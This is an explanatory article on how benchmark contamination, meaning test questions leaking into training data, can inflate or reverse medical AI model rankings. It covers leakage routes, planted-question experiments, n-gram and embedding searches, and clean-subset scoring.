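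A company involved in a study can influence the result without anyone changing a score. It can choose the tasks, the competitors and the timing, and it may not publish a comparison that it loses. Blind grading cannot prevent any of this. Feng and colleagues published their data, which partly addresses the problem because other researchers can have new graders rate the same answers. Researchers cannot do this for the NYU team's study because its queries are unpublished.

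Differences in model versions are a weaker explanation for the 2026 reversal than they first seem. Feng and colleagues tested newer versions of GPT and Claude, which should have made them harder for OpenEvidence to beat. Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ranked above OpenEvidence in one and below it in the other. OpenEvidence may have improved between the tests, but it doesn't number its versions, so nobody can tell how much it changed. The studies also accessed OpenEvidence differently. Feng's team collected its answers through the API to avoid the formatting errors and cut-off text that copying from the website can cause, while the NYU team had to collect them by hand. Both results are now partly out of date because OpenEvidence released three new models in September 2026.

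Web access can help a general model catch up with a clinical tool by letting it find and cite recent guidelines. In Feng and colleagues' study, OpenEvidence outperformed the frontier models even though they all had web search, so access to sources alone does not explain its lead. Which sources a system selects and how it presents them may matter more. CSEDB allowed no retrieval, so it did not test the models as a hospital might use them. Web search can also let a model find the answers to a public benchmark during the test.

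The instructions given to a general model could matter just as much. Feng and colleagues gave the frontier models each question with little guidance on how to answer a doctor, whereas OpenEvidence had built its whole product to answer doctors. In the CSEDB prompt experiment, structured instructions significantly raised DeepSeek-R1's safety score on the 60 sealed cases. Its effectiveness score also rose, but not significantly. A hospital might therefore close some of the gap that Feng and colleagues found by adding good instructions and a search of trusted sources to a frontier model. This would amount to building its own clinical tool without any medical training of the model's weights.

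## How test questions reach a model and what they do to its score

Spichak reports that OpenEvidence objected to the NYU study partly over what its cofounder, Daniel Nadler, called "the obvious data contamination issue". A comparison can still be fair despite leakage, because all the models may have been trained on the same questions. To judge the objection, a reader would need to know how many of the questions were in each model's training data, whether the answers were included, and how much of this material the model still retained when it was tested.

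### Routes from a medical test into a model

The simplest way for test questions to reach a model is through copies on the web. MedQA's makers took its questions from free websites, and other sites have since copied the finished benchmark. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested 14 models on four medical benchmarks and describe such tests as widely mirrored online. They got MedQA and MedMCQA from Hugging Face, a public site for datasets and models. A developer who collects billions of web pages will probably collect some of these copies unintentionally. Any specialised model built on a model trained on those pages starts with the same exposure.

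Test makers also reuse published case reports, because each one comes with a diagnosis. In a *Science* study summarised by epocrates, a medical reference service, OpenAI's o1 included the correct diagnosis in its list of possibilities for 78.3% of 143 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The journal publishes the diagnosis along with the case, so a model's training data may include the answer, either from the journal or from articles discussing the case. The case challenges that Dorfner and colleagues took from the same journal carry the same risk.

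Medical fine-tuning sets often include the official training questions of MedQA and MedMCQA. Using them is legitimate, but a random split like MedQA's can put one of two nearly identical questions in the training set and the other in the test set. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) found near-duplicates, or questions that gave away another's answer, in all the common benchmarks they examined. A specialised model tuned on the training questions benefits from these near-duplicates, while a general model may not. Medprompt, which adds the five most similar training questions to the prompt, would include the near-duplicate of a test question.

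Synthetic questions can carry test material from one model to another. Google trained MedGemma partly on about 200,000 questions written by a larger general model. If that model had memorised parts of MedQA, some of its questions could have been reworded test questions, and MedGemma would have learned from them even though nobody had put the test into its training data. There is no evidence that this happened, but it would be hard to detect because a reworded question shares few exact phrases with the original.

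A model can have an advantage when its training data and the test questions have the same author, even if no question leaks. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes models fine-tuned on Greek mathematical reasoning written by a commercial model.

A 2026 study tested a base model and fine-tuned versions that had learned from a family of commercial models. The test used school mathematics problems translated into Greek, some by people and some by the same commercial family. The base model scored about five points lower on the machine-translated problems than on the human-translated ones, while the fine-tuned versions scored one to three points higher. The base model scored highest on the human translations alone, but a fine-tuned model scored highest when the machine-translated problems were included. A medical model that learned from one company's model could gain in the same way on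 test questions written by that company's models.

Researchers also rewrite exam questions for new purposes. *MEDEC* (2024), which tests whether models can spot errors in clinical notes, turned MedQA questions into short notes by writing an answer into each patient description. *MExAS* (2026) used a script to do the same with MedQA, MedMCQA and the professional medicine part of MMLU, producing 7,876 notes. A training corpus containing such notes would hold the questions and their answers, but no options or other signs of an exam. Some notes would train a model on the wrong answer, because both datasets include deliberate errors. Reworded test items do get past filters. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports many same-meaning copies of test items, though not medical ones, in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had tried hard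 to remove duplicates.

Translation also changes a question's wording but keeps its content. Doll and colleagues tested their German models on machine-translated questions, which a model might recognise from the English originals. Such recognition probably had little effect on their main comparison, because each adapted model and its base had the same original training corpus.

A model with web search can look up the answer during the test, even if it never saw the question in training. OpenEvidence lists a content agreement with the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine* from February 2025. Access to the journal would make its case reports a poor test of the product unless the tester blocked those articles. Choosing cases published after the model's training ended would not help, since a search can find those too.

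### Reading medicine is not leakage

Training data is most likely to inflate a model's score when it includes a test question together with its answer. For example, one MedQA question describes a 27-year-old with pain on urination and a negative culture. A model trained on a web page with this question and its answer can pick "chlamydia" without knowing any medicine. A page with the question but no answer does little more than make the wording familiar. A textbook may explain that chlamydia inflames the urethra and does not grow in an ordinary urine culture. A model that learns this has gained medical knowledge that will help it with any other question about the infection.

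The best evidence that leaked test questions raise scores more when their answers leak too comes from machine translation. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, inserted test sentences into the pre-training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. Some models saw only the original sentences, some only the reference translations, and some both. The researchers scored the models with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Seeing both raised the larger model's score by up to 30 points and the smaller one's by up to about 9. Seeing only one gave small, inconsistent gains, which were about the same on a newer test that the models had not seen. Answering exam questions is a different task, but seeing a question without its answer is similar to seeing a sentence without its translation.

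For some tests, however, even the source text can reveal the answer. PubMed training data probably includes the conclusions that PubMedQA leaves out, and a model that has memorised that statins reduced atrial fibrillation can answer the question about them without interpreting the figures. This counts as leakage if the test is meant to measure reading, but not if it is meant to measure medical knowledge. The benefit seems small in practice. The best score in Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests was 81.6%, barely above GPT-4's 81.2% in 2023.

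### How leakage can reverse a ranking

Let $c$ be the share of test questions that a model has seen, $s$ its accuracy on those questions, and $u$ its accuracy on the rest. Its observed score $A$ is the weighted average

$$A = c\,s + (1-c)\,u$$

A tester who knows $A$, $c$ and $s$ can work out the accuracy on unseen questions:

$$u = \frac{A - c\,s}{1-c}$$

Suppose a general model scores 92% and a specialised model 90%. The general model's training data contained 30% of the test questions and the specialised model's contained 5%, and each model answers 98% of those questions correctly. Accuracy on the remaining questions, $u$, is then (0.92 − 0.30 × 0.98) / 0.70 ≈ 89.4% for the general model and (0.90 − 0.05 × 0.98) / 0.95 ≈ 89.6% for the specialised one.

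| Hypothetical model | Observed score | Questions seen | Accuracy on seen questions | Accuracy on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 92% | 30% | 98% | 89.4% |
| Specialised | 90% | 5% | 98% | 89.6% |

The general model's two-point lead has become a deficit of 0.2 points, which is effectively a tie. If the specialised model had also seen 30% of the questions, its accuracy on the rest would be 86.6%, and the general model would still be ahead. When $c$ and $s$ are the same for both models,

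$$A_1 - A_2 = (1-c)(u_1-u_2)$$

If two models have seen the same share of the test questions, their scores understate the gap in ability, but this leakage cannot change which model is ahead unless both have seen the whole test. The weaker model can come out ahead if it has seen more of the questions, or if both have seen the same ones and it remembers them better.

Leakage adds $c(s-u)$ to a score, which is 2.6 points for the general model in the example. A model that already gets 90% of unseen questions right can gain at most ten points, even if it has seen every question. Leakage therefore cannot explain a large gap between two strong models, but it can easily explain a gap of two or three points, and many of the gaps between leading models are no larger.

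This calculation assumes the unseen questions are a fair sample of the whole test, but they may not be. Websites may copy questions about common diseases more often, and those questions may also be easier. If the general model would have got 98% of its seen questions right without having seen them, leakage added nothing and its true score is 92%. At 94%, its true score would be 90.8%.

Nananukul and Kejriwal's data illustrate the difficulty. They showed each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question, on the theory that success suggests the model has seen it. The best models managed this for about a quarter of the questions. On average, models scored 7.4 points higher on the questions they could reconstruct. Memory may explain this gap, but a distinctive set of options could also make a question easier both to reconstruct and to answer. Even if the gap came entirely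 from memory, leakage on a quarter of the questions would add only about two points. (This is a rough figure, because a model can fail to reconstruct a question that it has seen.)

The formula can also underestimate leakage. In the Olmo 3 study, fine-tuning on reworded test items raised accuracy on other items from the same benchmark. Leaked questions can therefore raise $u$ as well as $s$, perhaps because they teach the model the style of the test.

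### What planted test questions do

Researchers can avoid the problem of easy questions by planting test questions in the training data and letting chance decide which ones. Bordt and colleagues did this with a mixture of seven multiple-choice benchmarks, which included MMLU but no dedicated medical test. They trained models from scratch, inserting each chosen question between 4 and 144 times at random points, and kept 10,000 questions out. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when a model trained on about 20 tokens per weight:

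| Weights in the model | Questions kept out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Twelve copies of the test questions in the training data raised the largest model's accuracy by 30 points. In preliminary trials, a single copy often changed accuracy by only one or two points, about the margin of error.

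Current models usually train on far more text for their size, and further training makes a model forget test questions it saw earlier. Bordt and colleagues planted questions early in the training of the 124-million-weight model and then continued with fresh text. After about 100 more tokens per weight, even questions planted 144 times gave no measurable advantage. They also inserted four copies of four benchmarks into the training of a partly trained OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, which raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points. Continuing for 13% of the remaining training time erased 87% of that gain, leaving about two points. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) ran a similar experiment on a 1-billion-weight OLMo-2 model and also found that the model almost completely forgot minor leakage.

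These results suggest that a single copy of MedQA early in a frontier model's pre-training would have little effect on its score. Many copies scattered across the web are more worrying, because in both Bordt's and Kocyigit's experiments, test items spread evenly through training had a stronger lasting effect than items concentrated at one point. Forgetting also depended on new text, since some of the advantage remained when Bordt and colleagues kept repeating the same 100 million tokens after inserting the questions.

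Leaks are more dangerous during fine-tuning than earlier in training, because little or no training follows it. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared two versions of the general model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One was trained on 15,000 clean examples, and the other on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six mathematics and science benchmarks. The first averaged 42.5% on those benchmarks and the second 53.3%. A third version, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, reached 61.2%, so training on enough clean data worked better than leakage. A specialised model can be more vulnerable to leakage than a general one, contrary to the assumption behind OpenEvidence's objection that general models benefit most. The specialised model may be trained on test questions during a short final round, while the general model was trained on them among trillions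 of other tokens.

Leaks seem to matter less when a model has to write out a long answer. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) added up to 3,162 copies of the test set from MATH, a collection of competition maths problems, to the pre-training data. Models scored close to the uncontaminated level with ten copies or fewer, and scores rose sharply at around 100. Long solutions were harder to reproduce than short ones. Open-ended medical tests such as HealthBench may therefore be harder to memorise than MedQA, but the largest model tested had only 344 million weights, and larger models memorise more easily.

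Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether leaked test questions help a model when the training text words them differently from the test. In Schaeffer's study, the advantage disappeared entirely when the team reworded the problems or changed their numbers. In the Olmo 3 study, reworded copies in the training text raised accuracy by up to 22 points on a reasoning benchmark, while a control benchmark stayed flat. The results may differ because Schaeffer's models were tiny and had to reproduce entire solutions. Results can also vary between otherwise similar models. When *CleanScore* (2026) planted public test questions in two model families, the advantage on the public wording grew in only one of them.

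Leakage through translation has also raised scores in experiments. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) introduced the method of training models on translated test sets and then testing them in English. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, fine-tuned four models on English practice questions, with or without Arabic translations of the MMLU test questions, and then gave them the English test:

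| Model | Without the Arabic test questions | With all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.2% | 43.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 22.0% | 28.4% |

Two standard checks for memorisation that used only English text mostly missed the effect. The gains may be larger than they would be in practice, because the models were tested straight after fine-tuning. Some of the improvement could also have come from extra practice, and no comparison model was trained on an equal number of Arabic questions from outside the test to rule this out. Gemma, for instance, initially scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may have come from learning the answer format. On a second test, in which the model finds the answer in a supplied passage, results were mixed and Mistral's score fell sharply. Memorisation is less useful when the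 passage is supplied, so tests of extracting facts from clinical notes may be less vulnerable to leakage than exam questions.

### What a perfect MedQA score can mean

In September 2026, OpenEvidence's new model, Darwin, correctly answered all 660 questions in a MedQA set. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*. These percentages correspond to two, five and six wrong answers. A model with Claude's error rate would get a perfect score on about one in seven such sets by luck, so the result does not show that Darwin is better than Claude.

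MedQA's usual test set is about twice as large, and TechTarget does not explain how OpenEvidence arrived at 660. The selection matters because some MedQA questions are faulty. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), US primary care physicians reviewed the test. They answered each question, choosing as many options as they thought right, then saw the official answer and reconsidered. The researchers flagged a possible error in the key if a physician still rejected the official answer, and ambiguity if more than one option still seemed right. They also flagged questions that physicians said lacked necessary information, then recalculated their model's accuracy without the flagged questions.

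*FindTheFlaws* (2025) examined 319 MedQA questions, and GPT-4's answers had differed from the key on 80% of them. Clinicians agreed with the key only slightly more than half the time, and on 97 questions neither of the two clinicians chose the official answer. These disagreements don't prove that all 97 keys are wrong, because the questions were unusually hard and most of the clinicians had trained or worked in the United Kingdom, where standard treatment sometimes differs from American practice. Choosing mostly questions that GPT-4 missed also favours faulty ones, since a good model will often disagree with a wrong key, so the rate of faulty questions in the whole test should be much lower. *MExAS* started with 531 notes from *MEDEC*, an earlier dataset built from MedQA, and discarded 48 for another defect, text that referred to a missing figure.

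A perfect score on a test with a faulty answer key would be a reason for suspicion. Suppose that 13 of 660 official answers, or 2%, were wrong. A model that always gave the medically correct answer would score 98%. To score 100%, a model would have to match all 13 errors. It could do that by memorising the key, or by learning from similar questions which answers examiners tend to want, even where those are outdated or mistaken.

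The more innocent explanation is that the 660 questions may have come from a cleaned version of the test. This fits the other models' scores well, since models from three different companies all scored above 99%. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, the best models scored 94.7% on the full test set, though that study did not include these models. But leakage could produce the same pattern if all four models had learned the answer key. We cannot tell which explanation is right from the scores alone, but a list of the 660 questions would help, as would Darwin's answers to the questions left out.

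OpenEvidence has said little publicly about how Darwin reached its score. TechTarget mentions no leakage check and does not say whether the models could search the web during the test. When the company announced an earlier 100% score on the US medical licensing exam, Nadler credited six months of work that included training a more advanced model to reason step by step, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model*. Darwin is available only by application, which makes it harder for outsiders to repeat the test.

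The company itself warns against reading too much into benchmarks because they test a model working alone, while doctors use clinical tools as an aid. It says a good answer is one that helps a physician make a better decision. Darwin's other results also show that MedQA is now of little use for judging the best models. Darwin scored 72.8% on MedXpertQA, a harder medical exam, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*.

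## Searching the training text for test questions and removing them

The most direct way to find out whether a model has seen a test is to search its training text for the questions. This search, called a corpus check, is good at finding exact copies of questions but often misses reworded ones. Only someone who has the training text can run it.

### How a corpus check works

Most published checks follow these steps:

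1. Software converts the test questions and the training text to lower case and strips the punctuation, so that small differences in formatting do not hide a copy.
2. It cuts each question into overlapping runs of $n$ words or tokens, which researchers call n-grams. A question of $L$ words gives $L-n+1$ runs.
3. It compares these runs with the training text, using an index to make the search fast.
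4. It applies a threshold. Under the strictest rule, a single shared run is enough to flag a question. Other rules require the shared runs to cover a minimum share of the question.
5. It labels each question as matched or clean. The clean questions form the clean subset.

The share in step 4 is

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{words of the question that lie in a shared run}}{\text{all words of the question}}$$

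Suppose a test contains this invented question: "A 45-year-old man comes to the emergency department because of chest pain for two hours. His neck veins are distended and his lungs are clear. Which drug must he avoid?" (The answer is nitroglycerin. The signs suggest a heart attack affecting the right side of the heart, in which nitroglycerin can make the blood pressure collapse.) After step 1 the question has 32 words, which give 25 runs of eight. Suppose also that the training text contains four passages:

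- A quiz website has copied the question word for word.
- A study guide has edited it: "A 54-year-old man comes to the emergency room because of chest pain for three hours. His neck veins are distended and his lungs are clear. Which medicine must he avoid?"
- A lecturer has paraphrased it: "Two hours after the onset of chest pain, a middle-aged man has bulging neck veins but no crackles in his lungs. Name the medicine that could harm him."
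- A textbook begins an unrelated case: "A 45-year-old man comes to the emergency department because of a swollen ankle."

| Passage | Longest shared run | One shared run of 8 | One shared run of 13 | Coverage by runs of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 32 words | Caught | Caught | 100% |
| Edited copy | 12 words | Caught | Missed | 75% |
| Paraphrase | 3 words | Missed | Missed | 0% |
| Swollen ankle | 12 words | Wrongly flagged | Ignored | 38% |

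Requiring a shorter run of matching words catches more edited copies but also flags more stock phrases. Here no run length separates the edited copy from the swollen-ankle passage, because each shares 12 consecutive words with the question. Coverage by short runs separates them at a 50% threshold. *Optimsyn* (2026), a paper on generating synthetic training data, used this kind of coverage rule with five-token runs. No version of the check catches the paraphrase.

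The search has to be fast, because a modern pre-training corpus contains trillions of tokens. A developer who wants to clean the text before training usually indexes the test. MedQA's 1,273 test questions contain only about 140,000 runs of eight, which fit easily in memory, so a program can read the corpus once and look up each run in the index. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, indexed 208 benchmarks this way. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes another open model, saved time by checking the text only at regular intervals and examining the words on either side whenever a run matched.

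Indexing the corpus instead makes it easier to search for a new test later. One such index, a suffix array, lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. This puts all copies of a phrase next to each other, so a program can find them by repeatedly halving the part of the list it has to search. For a trillion tokens this takes about 40 steps, since $2^{40}$ is roughly a trillion, but the list takes up several terabytes.

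### Choosing the length of the run

OpenAI's GPT-3 helped make matching runs of 13 words a common standard in 2020. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open training collection, still uses 13, but its software removes very common words first, so each run spans a longer stretch of the original text. It also ignores exam instructions and any run that occurs in the benchmark's own training questions. This avoids many false alarms, but it could also miss a test question that is nearly identical to one of those training questions.

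Chinese text has no spaces between words, so developers must decide what to count as a word. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), a study of synthetic textbooks, counted each Chinese character as half a word and discarded any book that shared a run of 13 words with a test question. This removed 579 books, about 0.07% of the text. The study describes its counts as upper bounds on true leakage because even a partial overlap triggers the rule, but it acknowledges that the check cannot find paraphrases.

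Stock phrases are a particular problem in medicine, where thousands of case descriptions open in the same way. One remedy is to ignore phrases that are too common to have come from a test. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tried runs of 8 to 13 and skipped any that occurred more than 10,000 times in the corpus. According to the paper, runs that occur more than about 300 times are common phrases rather than test content, so the 10,000 cutoff still removes a lot of harmless text.

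In *MeditronFO*, the software first picks out every training example that shares a run of only eight tokens with a test question. It then compares the two texts token by token and removes the example only if they differ by no more than half. In the invented case, this would remove the training example that is an edited copy and keep the one about the swollen ankle.

### What searches for medical tests have found

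The most informative medical search is still the one Singhal and colleagues ran for Med-PaLM 2 in 2023, because Google also owned the base model and could search its pre-training corpus. They counted a question as matched if the whole question, or at least 512 consecutive characters of it, appeared in a document. They left out the answer options, because websites format and order them differently, so they could not tell from the search whether a matching page also gave the answer.

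By this rule, 12 of MedQA's 1,273 questions matched (0.9%), compared with 893 of MedMCQA's 4,183 (21.4%). MedMCQA may have leaked more, but the rule probably accounts for some of the difference. MedQA's vignettes are long, so most match only if a document contains a long copied passage. MedMCQA's questions are much shorter, and a question like "Which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy?" matches any document containing that sentence, even if it wasn't copied from the test.

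When Singhal and colleagues reduced the minimum length of a matching passage to 120 characters, the share of MedQA questions flagged rose from 0.9% to 11.2%. A routine list of normal vital signs can be 120 characters long, or about 20 words, so the shorter minimum probably flagged some questions that shared only stock phrases with the training text. The longer minimum probably missed some edited copies.

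*Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) applied the 512-character rule to 302 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found that 51 (16.9%) shared at least one passage of that length with the pre-training text. A case report is much longer than 512 characters, so some of these matches may be quoted excerpts without the diagnosis.

Most later studies searched only the data their own teams added. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-to-Verification*, used a language model to turn medical text into fill-in-the-blank questions and trained small general models on them. They searched the generated questions for runs of 22, 26 and 30 tokens from their 3,426 MedQA test questions, which came from the mainland Chinese exam, and found no matches. The length of the run can greatly affect the result, as the same search matched 30 of 9,500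 legal test questions at 22 tokens but only one at 30.

The medical result is weaker than it sounds because a language model had written the training questions in its own words, which made a 22-token match unlikely even if the source text contained exam questions. Yuan and colleagues also did not search the pre-training corpora of their base models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.

In *MedPsy*, Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues (2026) trained two small medical models from Qwen3, using only synthetic questions and the official training questions of public benchmarks. Their search still found matches in the training data for 157 of 14,223 test questions across seven benchmarks. Some of MedQA's training questions appeared in the test set of MedXpertQA, and some of MedMCQA's in the test set of AfriMedQA, a benchmark of African medical questions. A developer who uses only official training questions can therefore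 still train on another benchmark's test questions.

Of the 157 matches, 125 were in the health subjects of MMLU. The most likely source is a set of public synthetic questions that Vitabile and colleagues used as a starting point, since its parts share names with MMLU subjects such as "college medicine" and "professional medicine". They do not identify the source.

| Search | Text searched | Rule for a match | Result |
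|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues | Base model's corpus | Whole question or 512 characters | 0.9% of MedQA questions, 21.4% of MedMCQA questions |
| Singhal and colleagues | Base model's corpus | Whole question or 120 characters | 11.2% of MedQA questions |
| Yuan and colleagues | Synthetic training questions | 22 to 30 tokens | No questions from MedQA's Chinese exam |
| Vitabile and colleagues | Added training data | String matching | 0.2% of MedQA questions, 11.5% of MMLU health questions |
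| *MeditronFO* | Added training data | 8 tokens, then alignment | 0.7% of training examples |

The last row counts training examples and the others count test questions, so its percentage is not comparable with theirs. *MeditronFO* removed 4,197 of 600,361 training examples, and all but 84 of those removed came from existing public question sets. Most of the removed examples matched test questions from MedMCQA (2,892) or PubMedQA (1,000), and 126 matched MedQA.

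### Searching for reworded questions

To find paraphrases, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. They usually compare two vectors $a$ and $b$ by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. As with runs of words, the researcher has to choose a threshold.

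*Med42* (2024) flagged every test question with a similarity above 0.8 to one of its training examples. It reports that most matches were rewordings of the same question, which a search for long runs of identical words could easily have missed. Others were long cases that shared much of their wording but ended in different questions.

Stock phrases still cause false matches at a higher threshold. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), on a medical reasoning model, used a threshold of 0.9 and found 12 similar pairs. On inspection, eight shared only generic wording, such as "A 45-year-old male presents with". The developers removed the other four from the training data, and the results did not change.

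Embeddings can also miss a detail that decides the answer. Two vignettes that differ only in whether the patient's potassium is low or high will probably get almost identical vectors, although the patients need opposite treatments. A person or a language model can compare such pairs more carefully, but comparing every test question with every training document would take far too much work. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a compromise used for a cybersecurity model. The developers looked for exact copies and shared 8-grams, then used embeddings to find pairs with a similarity between 0.75 and 0.95, and a language model to help compare possible paraphrases.

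These three teams searched only the data for later stages of training. Embedding an entire pre-training corpus means running a model over trillions of tokens, which takes far more computation than searching for matching runs of words. Most large corpora have therefore not been thoroughly searched for paraphrases, even where their developers report removing test questions.

### Keeping test questions out of the training text

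Once a search has found a match, the developer has to decide how much text to delete. *K2-Horizon* removed the whole document. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* removed the matching passage and up to 200 characters on each side, and discarded a document only if this split it more than ten times. Removing only the passage and its surroundings keeps more of the document, but on an exam-preparation page the explanation of the answer may be more than 200 characters from the question and so remain in the training text.

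Developers may search the training text for a benchmark's questions without removing the matches they find. *K2-Horizon* searched for 208 benchmarks but deleted matches only for the 18 on which it reported results. Anyone who later tests the model on one of the other 190 would need to search the training data again.

Developers can also leave out an entire source. *MeditronFO* dropped all 434 examples from one medical exam dataset before searching for individual matches. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis* kept the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s case reports out of its fine-tuning data, but they might already have been in the base model's training data.

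The text to remove from the training data depends on the test. PubMedQA's questions come from PubMed abstracts, so training on PubMed risks including the source of every question. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) removed every PubMed document that shared a 13-gram (a run of 13 consecutive words or tokens) with a question, its abstract or its answer. MedQA and MedMCQA questions come from exams, so PubMed articles are much less likely to contain them.

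A training cut-off date can rule out leakage without text matching. If the training text ends in 2021, it cannot contain a case first published in 2022. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis*, none of the case reports from 2022 or 2023 overlapped with the pre-training text. The model was also about as accurate on those 65 reports as on the 238 older ones, which suggests that leakage had not raised its score much. A cut-off date is less reliable if the developer updates the model later or if the test reuses older material.

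Benchmark makers can put a marker string, a long random sequence of characters, in every file of the test. A developer can then delete any training document that contains the string, without needing a copy of the questions. This works only if people who copy the questions also copy the marker, and someone who pastes a single vignette into a forum probably won't.

None of these methods reliably catches translated questions, and *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that its own search misses them. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a collection of English text translated into 36 languages. It suggests a partial solution, which is to search the English originals before translating them. The collection's makers did this for an experiment but not for the collection they released. A developer who trains, say, a German medical model on the released collection could therefore include translated test questions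 that an English search would not find.

### Full scores and clean-subset scores

After a model is trained, its developer can still remove the matched questions from the test and recalculate the score on the rest, the clean subset. A good report gives both the full score and the clean-subset score, along with the number of questions removed. The clean-subset score is an estimate of $u$, the accuracy on unseen questions in the leakage formula.

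On MedMCQA, Med-PaLM 2 answered 75.0% of the matched questions correctly and 70.5% of the clean ones. Its full score was therefore about 71.5%, one point above its clean-subset score. MedMCQA was the only one of the nine benchmarks where the gap between matched and clean questions was larger than chance would explain (4.6 points, 95% confidence interval 1.3 to 7.7).

The MedQA comparison is weak evidence about leakage because only 12 questions matched the training text. Med-PaLM 2 got 11 of them right (91.7%), compared with 85.3% of the clean questions. One more mistake would have lowered its score on the matched questions to 83.3%, below its score on the clean ones.

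The copied questions may be easier than the rest, so memorisation is not the only possible reason for a real gap. Short questions also match more easily under most rules. Topics that appear in many copied questions probably also appear in many textbooks, so a model may know them well without having memorised any question.

One way to separate these explanations is to score other models on the same two sets of questions. Vitabile and colleagues did this for the 1,089 MMLU health questions, of which 964 were clean:

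| Model | Trained on MedPsy's data? | Full score | Clean-subset score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedPsy-4B | Yes | 89.7% | 88.6% | −1.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, its base model | No | 85.9% | 84.3% | −1.6 |
| MedPsy-1.7B | Yes | 82.7% | 81.5% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, its base model | No | 72.5% | 70.1% | −2.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | No | 90.5% | 89.7% | −0.8 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | No | 67.7% | 64.8% | −2.9 |

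Every model scored lower on the clean questions, including the four that had not trained on MedPsy's data. The removed questions must therefore have been easier than the rest, unless all the models had encountered them in other training data. MedGemma-1.5-4B's scores imply that it answered about 90% of the removed questions correctly, compared with 65% of the others.

The most useful comparison is with the base models. After the matched questions were removed, MedPsy-4B's lead over Qwen3-4B grew slightly, from 3.8 points to 4.3, and the smaller model's lead over its base grew from 10.2 to 11.3. If the leads had come from memorising those questions, they should have shrunk. This is good evidence that word-for-word copies in the added data did not produce MedPsy's gains on this test. It is not conclusive, because the base models already got most of the removed questions right, which left MedPsy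 little room to improve on them.

A clean-subset score can also be too high, because questions stay in the subset if the search missed paraphrased or translated copies of them in the training text. *Med42* reports that its scores barely changed after similar questions were removed. This is more reassuring than the same result from a search for long runs of matching text, because *Med42* used embeddings, which catch many rewordings. But its search covered only the data from the last stage of training.

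### Leakage that a specialised model inherits

Different organisations often control the text used to train a specialised model. A company or university that builds a medical model from Llama or Qwen can search the medical text it added, but not the base model's pre-training corpus, because Meta and Alibaba have not released theirs. Its search therefore misses any test questions in that corpus.

Leakage inherited from the base model matters little when researchers compare a medical model with that base model, but it matters much more when they compare one built on Qwen with a model such as GPT or Gemini. Each model learned from a different corpus, and outsiders cannot search these corpora to find out which model saw more of the test.

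*MeditronFO* compares what the developers of medical models have released:

| Medical model | Is the base model fully open? | Is the added medical data public? |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron-70B and Meditron-3 | No | No |
| MedGemma-27B | No | No |
| BioMistral | No | Yes |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | No | Yes |
| Aloe Beta | No | Yes |
| MeditronFO, Gemma 3 version | No | Yes |
| MeditronFO, Apertus, OLMo-2 and EuroLLM versions | Yes | Yes |

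Readers can search the training data of a fully open model themselves, because its developers have released the data and code as well as the weights. Without open data, readers have to rely on the developer's own search, if there was one. Google is better placed than most developers because it makes both Gemma and MedGemma and could search the training text of each, as it did for Med-PaLM 2. Baichuan seems to have published no such search for its medical models.

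The makers of medical datasets rarely document a search for leaked test questions. In *From Knowledge to Inference*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared ten medical and public health datasets, including MedQA, and marked only two, one of them their own, as having had any leakage detection.

Test questions can also enter through synthetic data, if the model that wrote the data saw them in its own training. Baichuan-M3 wrote the answers used to train MedPsy, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote those for *MeditronFO*. The weights of Baichuan-M3 and gpt-oss-120b are public but their training text is not, so outsiders cannot search it for test questions.

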